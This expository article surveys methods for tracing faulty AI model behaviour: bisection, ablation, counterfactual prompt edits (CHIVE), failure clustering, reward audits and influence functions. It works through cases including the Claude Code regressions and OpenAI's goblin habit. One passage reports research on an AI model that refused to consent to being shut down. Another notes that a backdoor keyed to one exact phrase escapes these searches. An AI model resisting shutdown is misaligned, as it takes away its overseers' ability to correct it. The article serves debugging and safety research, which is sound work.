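A single wrong test result can make the search blame the wrong change, because it never returns to the half it has discarded. The open-source developer jankara points out in *Git stochastic bisection* that the search then ends in an unrelated part of the history. If change 20 introduced the fault but the version with 32 changes happens to pass, the search moves on to changes 33 to 64. All of these later versions contain the fault, so if the remaining tests are right, they all fail and the search blames change 33. An engineer can catch the error by testing the versions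 just before and just after the blamed change many more times, since both would fail in this case.

Repeating each test also helps. If engineers run every test three times and take the majority result, each verdict is right 99.3% of the time and all six are right about 96% of the time, but this takes 18 runs instead of six. Repetition corrects only random errors, so it does not help if the test conditions never trigger the bug.

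A more efficient method keeps a probability for every change and never rules one out completely on weak evidence. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool that does this, for cases such as a machine-learning pipeline that used to pass an evaluation 95% of the time and now passes 75%. The worked example has four changes, each with a 25% chance of being the culprit. The test fails 20% of the time before the culprit is added and 80% of the time afterwards. The tool tests the version that contains only the two oldest changes, and it fails. This is four times as likely if one of those two is the culprit, so they rise to 40% each and the two newer changes drop to 10% each. A second failure at the same version would raise the two older changes to about 47% each. The tool chooses each test by how much the result should reduce the uncertainty about which change is the culprit.

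A test can also fail when no change is to blame. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) examined 13,600 cases at Google in which a software test had passed on an earlier version and failed on a later one. In about 40% of them, the test had failed at random. Plain halving always returns a culprit, even when there is none. When there was a culprit, plain halving found it about 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a method that weighs probabilities and allows for the possibility that no change was to blame. The probabilistic method's larger advantage was in recognising random failures. But it assumes that a broken version always fails its test, which is reasonable for much ordinary software but wrong for a model that gives a bad answer one time in twenty.

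Engineers can find a faulty change in fewer tests by treating recent changes as the likelier cause. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) studied 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects in *BISCEPTER* and found that half of the changes that caused the bugs were in the latest 0.69% of a project's history. In simulations that assumed every test result was right, splitting the history by probability instead of by number of changes cut the average search from 17.12 tests to 12.73. Old bugs take more tests this way, and one introduced in 2013 and reported in 2020 needed 21 instead of 17.

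Halving also needs a version that works. The developers of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, have a tool that looks for one automatically. According to V8's *Flake bisect*, the tool first increases the number of times it repeats the test until there are enough failures to measure. It then checks older versions, doubling the distance back each time, until it reaches one without failures. Finally, it searches between that version and a failing one. The tool cannot handle one-in-a-million failures or some that occur only when other tests are running at the same time.

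### When faults overlap

Binary search for a faulty change relies on every version working up to some point and every later version failing. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, gives three conditions for a fast search: once a change causes a failure, adding further changes must not cure it; there should be only one independent cause; and every combination of changes should give a clear test result.

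A workaround breaks the first condition. Suppose change 10 of 64 introduces a bug, change 25 adds a workaround that hides it, and change 50 removes the workaround. Versions 10 to 24 fail, versions 25 to 49 work, and all versions from 50 on fail. The search tests versions 32, 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49, and identifies change 50 as the cause. In one sense this is correct, since undoing change 50 stops the failure and restoring it brings the failure back, but the bug has been in the system since change 10. Similarly, for Anthropic's compiler bug, a search of the company's own changes would have ended at the August rewrite, which had correctly fixed the precision problem. The fault in approximate top-k would still have been there.

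When two separate faults produce the same symptom, engineers may wrongly rule out a change that contributed to it. If each of two independent faults spoils 5% of answers, about 9.8% are bad in total. Removing either fault leaves 5% bad, so a test that checks only whether bad answers still occur will fail both times, and neither change will seem to matter. Engineers have to compare the rates of bad answers instead. Something similar happened with Sonnet 4 in late August 2025, when at least two of the three faults affected it. Anthropic reports that different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, made the problem look like random degradation.

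Some failures occur only when two changes are both present. Zeller's method handles these by keeping one half of the changes in place while it searches the other. In the following example, the two changes are 3 and 6.

| Test | Changes applied | Result | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Works | |
| 2 | 5–8 | Works | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1–2 and 5–8 | Works | |
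| 4 | 3–4 and 5–8 | Fails | |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fails | Change 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5–6 | Fails | |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Works | Change 6 is needed |

An ordinary binary search, which adds the changes in the order programmers made them, would have identified change 6 alone as the cause, because adding it first completed the combination.

The method also works for far larger searches. A new release of GDB, a debugging program, no longer worked with another program that Zeller used, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. Zeller's tool grouped them into 8,721 separate edits. Testing these one by one, at about six minutes each, would have taken 37 days. The tool needed 470 tests and 48 hours, partly because most of the early combinations did not give a usable result. When it kept together edits from the same directory or file and edits that used the same names, it needed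 only 289 tests and 20 hours. Both searches traced the failure to the same line, where "arguments" had been changed to "argument list" in a message. The new wording was correct English, but the other program relied on the old one, so a person still had to decide which program to fix.

### Removing one component at a time

An engineer can also look for the fault without using the system's history, through ablation, which means removing one component at a time and measuring what changes. Ablation suits system prompts because each line is easy to remove. A prompt of 30 lines needs 30 ablations, plus a measurement of the full prompt for comparison. Testing every pair of lines would take another 435 ablations.

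Removing a line from the full prompt can reveal an instruction that causes harm only in combination with others, which an engineer would miss by testing each line by itself. This kind of ablation can overlook duplicate instructions, though. If the prompt contains two instructions to be brief, removing either one alone may have no effect.

Ablation found one of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026.

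| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The product seemed less intelligent |
| Past reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

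Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API, through which other companies' programs use the same models, and the software that runs the models were unaffected. This narrowed the search to Claude Code and related products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports widespread speculation among customers that the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. The unaffected API is evidence against a general cut in quality, although customers had only Anthropic's word that it was unaffected.

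The first change, making medium the default effort setting, was deliberate, so the engineers did not have to search for this cause. The setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. The company announced the new default inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. After more complaints, Anthropic accepted that users disagreed with the trade-off and reversed the decision.

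The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after a break. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that the reasons for each edit remain available. The servers make this cheaper by keeping a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache. After an hour without activity, the cache would be gone, and the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once before resending the conversation. Instead, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning with every request for the rest of the session. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning behind the current step.

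These deletions also kept changing the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copies. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. An engineer might easily have treated the faster usage and the forgetfulness as separate problems.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short tests missed it. The display change hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had, and an internal experiment with message queuing also made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

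The third change was the 25-word instruction, which also limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no drop in its evaluations. Ablation later revealed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a false alarm less likely.

Anthropic also had its automated reviewer recheck the code that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. The test covered only one bug, and the people who set it up already knew where the bug was. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or false alarms. Still, the test suggests that a reviewer needs to see all the code involved, because the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning. Anthropic is now giving its review tool access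 to additional repositories.

All six repairs in the two incidents changed something outside the model, such as a routing rule, a default setting or a line of the prompt. The engineers relied on dates, code, user reports and comparisons, and Anthropic does not describe anyone reading the model's activations or weights in either case. They did have to understand the sampling code down to the rounding of individual numbers. The same models had also recently worked well in the same products, an advantage that debuggers often lack. A habit learned in training is carried in the model's weights, so it can appear on every platform at once, and a search through the product's history would trace it only to the day the new model arrived.

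## Finding the cause by changing the input

An engineer can find out what in the input triggers a behaviour, even if the model learned that behaviour in training. The engineer forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it with a counterfactual edit, samples new answers and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the edit. This is a black-box method, so anyone who can control the whole prompt and run it many times can use it.

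### An error caused by two names

Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B made a mistake that is easy to study this way. A user asked it to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so adding 2 gives one from 2 to 11. Gemma usually went through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

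In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe an AI agent testing the hypothesis that the names `max` and `min` caused the error by making Gemma treat the two numbers as the limits of the range. The agent renamed them `a` and `b`, changed nothing else and sampled 30 new answers. The error appeared in 1 of the 30, down from 26 of 30 with the original names. If the names had no effect, a drop this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments.

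The agent also tried other edits.

| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed, to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` changed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` changed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Both names changed, to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Both names changed, to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Both names changed, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
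| Comment added to explain what the two numbers do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Changing either name removes most of the errors, so most of Gemma's errors depend on having both names together. The result for `upper` and `lower` suggests the meaning of the names matters more than the exact words. The rest of the script is not the cause, since the error is just as common without it.

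The last two rows are harder to interpret. The added comment reduced the error by only four answers out of 30, which could easily be chance. The agent's report rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to be helpful, because the error persisted when Gemma was asked to look for bugs. But that request also halved the error, so the names are not the only thing that affects it.

A user who knows this can rename the variables to avoid the error. The experiments don't show how Gemma learned to rely on the variable names rather than its own arithmetic, which someone would need to know to correct the training.

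### The CHIVE pipeline

The agent is part of CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour and investigates it automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. For each case worth investigating, it writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, such as whether the answer puts the top of the range at or near `max`. This question then stays fixed, so that the rates from different experiments are comparable.
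3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, with 30 new answers for each edit. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the yes/no question to every answer. In the thorough version, the agent also has to test the main rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. It checks that the yes/no question is a fair measure of the behaviour and that each edit changed what the agent said it changed. The researchers kept investigations with an average of at least 8 over five scores.

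The judge works separately from the agent, but both are Claude Opus 4.6, so they may overlook the same things.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The experiments account for $0.96 of this, the judging for $0.75 and the screening for $0.20. A lighter version, with ten answers per edit and one score from the judge, costs about $0.90. The researchers spent most of their effort on the screening instructions, because early versions flagged too many dull and similar behaviours.

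Karvonen and colleagues base their claims on the measured results rather than treating the agent's explanations as established, since many of those probably miss part of the cause. Each claim is that a particular edit will change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count it as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change can be as high as 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would misclassify many claims. Asking Gemma to find bugs changed its error rate by 43 points, so they discard that claim. The researchers used the remaining claims to test whether tools that read activations help to predict the effect of an edit, and found that the tools did not help.

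The thresholds also limit which behaviours CHIVE can study. The screening step excludes any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, because the rates would be too noisy. An engineer would need about 150 answers to each version of the prompt to find out whether an edit removes a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

### Edits that mislead

An edit may change more than one thing. If an engineer deletes a paragraph to test whether its content matters, the prompt also gets shorter. Deleting a different paragraph of the same length helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of the length. In CHIVE, the agent sometimes tested several factors together or made accidental changes to a long prompt, and a check for such edits removed about 10% of the claims.

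About another 10% failed when a second agent redid the edit from a description. An instruction such as "change the athlete to a musician" allows many wordings, and some of the original results depended on one particular wording.

Some behaviour is so unstable that almost any edit seems to matter. A model writing a story might call the main character Sarah, then switch to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. An engineer can check for this by making a few edits that should have no effect. If these change how often the behaviour occurs as much as the edit under test does, the experiment provides little evidence about the hypothesis.

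Random sampling adds its own noise. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this noise by keeping one response fixed and measuring how an edit to the prompt changes the probabilities of that response's tokens. This method requires access to the probabilities and measures the edit's effect on that response only.

An experiment can also test only the causes that someone thinks of, and a model's written reasoning may lead an investigator to test the wrong ones. When a user asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers. It wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

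Coming up with the right hypothesis may often be easy, though. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four behaviours whose causes an earlier paper had found by reading activations. The two papers share three authors. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data had paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. Two Claude models read a description of each behaviour and listed five possible causes, ten times over. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten lists. This is encouraging, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

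### Groups of inputs that fail

A single error is often part of a wider pattern, as *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. If an engineer finds other inputs on which the model fails, whatever those inputs have in common may be the cause. Programs that search for groups of related errors usually cluster the errors by similarity. A person or a language model then describes each cluster in words, and the last step is to test the description on new cases.

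An early example is Barlow, a method for image classifiers from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). It uses a second neural network to detect visual features in the images, such as a buckle or a dog collar. It then builds a decision tree, with at most three yes/no splits in a row, to find features whose presence or absence goes along with errors.

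Each group has an error rate, which is the share of its images that the model gets wrong, and an error coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in the group. Both matter because a group of two images can have an error rate of 100% and still contain almost none of the model's errors.

In one case, a standard classifier failed to recognise 30.9% of the purses in a set of photographs. It failed on 41.8% of the purses with little or no sign of a buckle, which accounted for 64% of its errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the other purses, about half the rate for that group.

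This is only a correlation. Purses without buckles may also be softer or more often photographed in someone's hand. To test the buckle itself, an engineer could edit it out of some photographs and see whether the classifier still recognises the purse. Singla and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work.

In a user study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft looked at Barlow's results. All 14 could describe at least one of the two groups they saw, and most could suggest a remedy, usually collecting more varied data. But the study did not check whether their descriptions were right.

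Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of a model's failures were correct in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. They collected other images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than its overall accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to test 136 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The rate was 35% when the students saw randomly chosen errors, 49% when they saw images grouped by a clustering program called PlaneSpot, and 73% with another called Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

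Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Among the two programs' descriptions, 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% overall. This is probably because the programs look for errors. Suppose a detector misses 20% of stop signs in any weather, and so misses about 100 in 500 snowy photographs. A program that groups errors could show an engineer 20 of these, making snow look like the problem. The engineer would have to check the other 400 snowy photographs, or new ones, to see that snow is not the cause.

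Students also drew different conclusions from the same images. Three students saw each group of images, and for 75% of the groups from the two programs, at least one described something different from the others.

Similar problems arise with language models. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated methods could rediscover types of questions that a model was known to answer badly. They scored each method's descriptions of these types from 1 to 5, where 4 meant a strong match. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5 in seven tests. Of two methods that clustered the questions first, one never scored above 3.25 and the other ranged from about 1.7 to 4.5. These scores measure only how well a method recovers known weaknesses,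 so a method could produce many false descriptions without losing points.

### ProbeLLM

Clustering existing errors works only if the test set contains enough of them. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, points out that fixed datasets cover some subjects much better than others and make it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure. A newer approach is to write test cases during the search.

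*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. It starts from questions in existing benchmarks and has another model write new ones. In a "macro" step, this model looks for a topic the search has not covered. In a "micro" step, it makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. It can run code and search the web to work out the correct answer, which a judge compares with the tested model's answer.

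To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score:

score = E/N + β√(ln P / N)

N is the number of new questions built on this one so far, E is how many of them the model got wrong, and P is the number built on the question one level up in the search tree. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose β is 1 and P is 20. One candidate has led to 8 failures in 16 attempts and scores 0.5 + 0.43 = 0.93. Another has led to one failure in four attempts and scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so ProbeLLM tries it next despite its lower failure rate.

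After the search, ProbeLLM clusters the failures by both the question and a description of the error, because a model can fail questions on the same topic for different reasons. A language model then describes each cluster using typical failures from its centre, failures from its edge, and similar questions that the model under test answered correctly. The correct answers help keep the description from becoming too broad.

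Huang and colleagues ran 500 attempts on each of 12 models, at less than $0.10 per test question. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM found 19 clusters with an average of 12.6 failures, while the existing benchmarks gave four clusters with an average of 60. Both sets of clusters contain about 240 failures in total, so the gain is in finer groups. When the researchers mixed failures from the two sources, few clusters contained both, which suggests that many of ProbeLLM's groups were also new. For GPT-5.2, one of five clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail in measurements of unpaired electrons.

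Between 32% and 51% of the failures in five models did not fit into any cluster. These may be isolated mistakes or parts of patterns with too few examples. Some may not be failures, since five human annotators judged only about 94% of the reference answers to be correct. GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on 29% of its questions. If about 6% of the reference answers to its questions were wrong, they could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

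The annotators rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures in the cluster. But this kind of fit did not predict correctness in the study by Johnson and colleagues. An engineer should still write new questions from the description, along with similar questions that lack the suspected feature, and compare the error rates. ProbeLLM is also limited to questions with checkable answers, so it would not find flattery or bad advice.

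### Rare triggers

As Stringham and colleagues point out, none of these methods can find a pattern that no test case contains. CHIVE's main evaluation used 4,714 prompts. If a phrase that triggers a failure occurs in one prompt out of 100,000, the chance that any of these 4,714 contains it is less than 5%. CHIVE also excludes conversations shorter than 400 characters or longer than 8,000, so it would miss a failure that appears only in very long ones.

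Writing new questions helps when questions similar to a failing one also fail, which ProbeLLM's search assumes. But a backdoor may respond only to one exact phrase. Questions that nearly match the phrase then get normal answers, so the results don't direct the search back to similar questions.

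## Tracing a behaviour to the training data or the reward

A counterfactual edit can show what triggers a failure, but it doesn't show how the model came to behave that way. Gemma might have learned to misread `max` and `min` from tutorials in which functions with those names return numbers between the two limits, or from a reward that favoured quick explanations over careful ones. A developer would correct the first cause by changing the data and the second by changing the reward.

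If a developer blocks the trigger for a behaviour without fixing its source in the training data or reward, the next model may show the same behaviour, because it often learns from the same data and rewards. This happened at OpenAI with a habit involving goblins.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

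Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found out where they were coming from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" added a system prompt that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Compared with the rest of ChatGPT, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of:

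(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, about 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses, or eight per 100. The other 100 mentions would be spread across the remaining 97,500 responses, or about one per 1,000.

If the goblins had come from a general internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across personalities. But their concentration in the Nerdy personality did not yet show that training was at fault, because its prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI's next comparison avoided both problems. Codex compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2%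 of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. Staff therefore tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit seemed to be spreading from responses with the prompt to those without it.

OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit. Training rewards a playful style, and because some of the rewarded outputs contain goblins, the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples, which makes the word even more common. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

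OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, the main trigger, in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The fixes to the reward and the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, so the only remedy left was the instruction in the Codex prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and also banned mentions of pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

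### How strong the evidence is

A reward with no preference for creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets, so 76.2% looks like a real preference. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. A neutral reward would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1% of the time, and Codex may have checked many rewards before one stood out. Stronger evidence is that the suspicious reward belonged to the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

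The percentage also does not measure how much higher the scores were. A reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, so the audit does not explain where the first goblins came from.

The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins, but OpenAI did not report such a test. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning itself and how much from the reused outputs.

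Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open-weight models. They fine-tuned copies of each model to mention goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested the copies under other prompts. Repeating this for three other behaviours gave 120 fine-tuned models. The goblin habit spread widely when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed with the training prompt when trained under some others. In general, a habit spread further if the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to the one it has with no system prompt. The distance between these two states correlated with how narrowly a habit stayed with its prompt, averaging 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

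The goblin rate ended up 61.9 percentage points higher under a prompt labelled "Playful" than the average under the other prompts. This gap can be compatible with OpenAI's finding because OpenAI compared proportional growth. If goblins went from 1% to 8% of answers with a prompt and from 0.01% to 0.08% without it, both rates would have grown eightfold, but the final gap would be almost 8 percentage points.

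Zhao and colleagues also found that an earlier round of fine-tuning without a system prompt made habits learned in a later round spread further, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. Companies usually train in several rounds, so a developer may have to look at the order of the rounds as well as their content.

### Auditing a reward

OpenAI's audit worked because its staff already knew which words to look for. Other audits test a reward for a list of common biases. Many rewards come from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026). They still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, which earlier work had tried to fix. They also found new problems, including a bias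 towards the style of particular models and sensitivity to the order of the answers.

Some newer methods look for biases that nobody has listed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a program that proposes reasons for a reward model's scores and discards those that fail a counterfactual test. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six possible biases, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. The researchers then used the biases to create new training data for three reward models, and all three did better on two tests of resistance to superficial cues.

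A search can also start from the human choices that a reward model would learn from. The program in *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences and rediscovered several known biases without hints. In questions about safety, the odds that people preferred an answer were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. This is not necessarily a fault, since refusing may have been right. In another part of the benchmark, the program tested 95 candidate features and found nothing, which could mean that there was no bias or that its rules could not express it.

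People outside a company usually cannot examine its rewards, so they have to infer them from the model's output. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on words such as "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts. In one of the studies, Juzek and Ward compared models and concluded that training on human preferences was a plausible contributor. An exploratory experiment with people did not settle how it happened.

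### Influence functions

Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to an output. The obvious way to measure this is to delete one example, train the model again and see what changes, but a dataset with a million examples would require a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The formula is:

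I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training example, and z′ is the case the engineer wants to explain.
- θ stands for the weights of the trained model.
- L is the loss, a number that measures the model's error on an example.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
- H, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It records how the gradient of the average training loss changes when the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Its effect is to give an example more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that the rest of the data hardly resists.
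- The raised ᵀ means that the formula multiplies matching entries of the two lists, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them, and adds up the products.

A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would increase the error on z′. To estimate how deleting z would change that error, the engineer multiplies the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

For example, a model might have a single weight θ and predict that every parcel will take θ days to arrive. Its loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)², where y is the true number of days, so the gradient is θ − y and H is 1. Nine parcels in the training data took 4 days, and the tenth is recorded as 14 because of a typing error. Training sets θ to the average, 5. A new parcel arrives after 2 days, so its loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 5 − 2 = 3.

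The gradient for the mistyped parcel is 5 − 14 = −9, so its influence is −(3 × 1 × −9) = 27. Deleting it should change the loss on the new parcel by −27/10 = −2.7. If the engineer deletes it and retrains, θ falls to 4 and the loss to 2, a change of −2.5. For one of the correct records, the formula predicts a change of +0.3, and retraining gives +0.34. The estimates are slightly off because the formula assumes a very small change, but they still clearly distinguish the bad record from the correct ones.

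Koh and Liang tested the method on a fault they had deliberately put into the data. They trained a simple model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The fault was hard to see in the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influences for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

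### Approximations for large models

The Hessian is the main obstacle with larger models. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 quintillion entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Engineers also need a gradient for every training example they want to score, and each gradient has one entry per weight. They can, however, multiply H⁻¹ by the gradient of z′ once and reuse the result for all the training examples.

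Several approximations make the calculation possible. The crudest, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients directly. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses each gradient and estimates the Hessian from the compressed versions. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open-source library of such methods, including the first open version of TrackStar.

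The theory fits language models less well than the parcel example. The formula assumes that training has found the one set of weights with the lowest loss, but developers stop training large models earlier, and many sets of weights may be equally good. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept that the scores poorly match the effects of retraining, and instead interpret the scores as the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model.

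Grosse and colleagues used a version of K-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they looked for the training texts behind an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the highest-scoring texts merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal seems lonely and asks why the crew must leave. This suggests that the assistant was imitating stories. But the researchers could search only part of the training text, and they analysed the pretrained models, without the fine-tuning that had also shaped the assistant.

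Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar, a method for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used it to search all 365 million passages in the pretraining set of an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25, a standard keyword search, was better at finding passages that stated a given fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and checked whether the fact became more probable. TrackStar's passages had the larger effect, even though many of them did not contain the fact and only made certain names or types of answer more likely.

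### Checking the scores by retraining

A stricter test is to train a model without the suspected data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this in *Under the Influence* (2026) with GPT-2-type models, which are tiny by current standards. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern. For the test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern. They also tested facts in a similar way.

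| What the model had to learn | Top-ten sentences that contain it, at best | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | 35% and 26% in two training sets | Worse |

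These scores come from subtracting each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. The right version alone was not enough for the third and fourth patterns. The subtraction is also unfair to keyword search on facts, because it cancels out every word the two versions share.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) supports this idea for 15 types of grammar. Deleting influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number of sentences at random.

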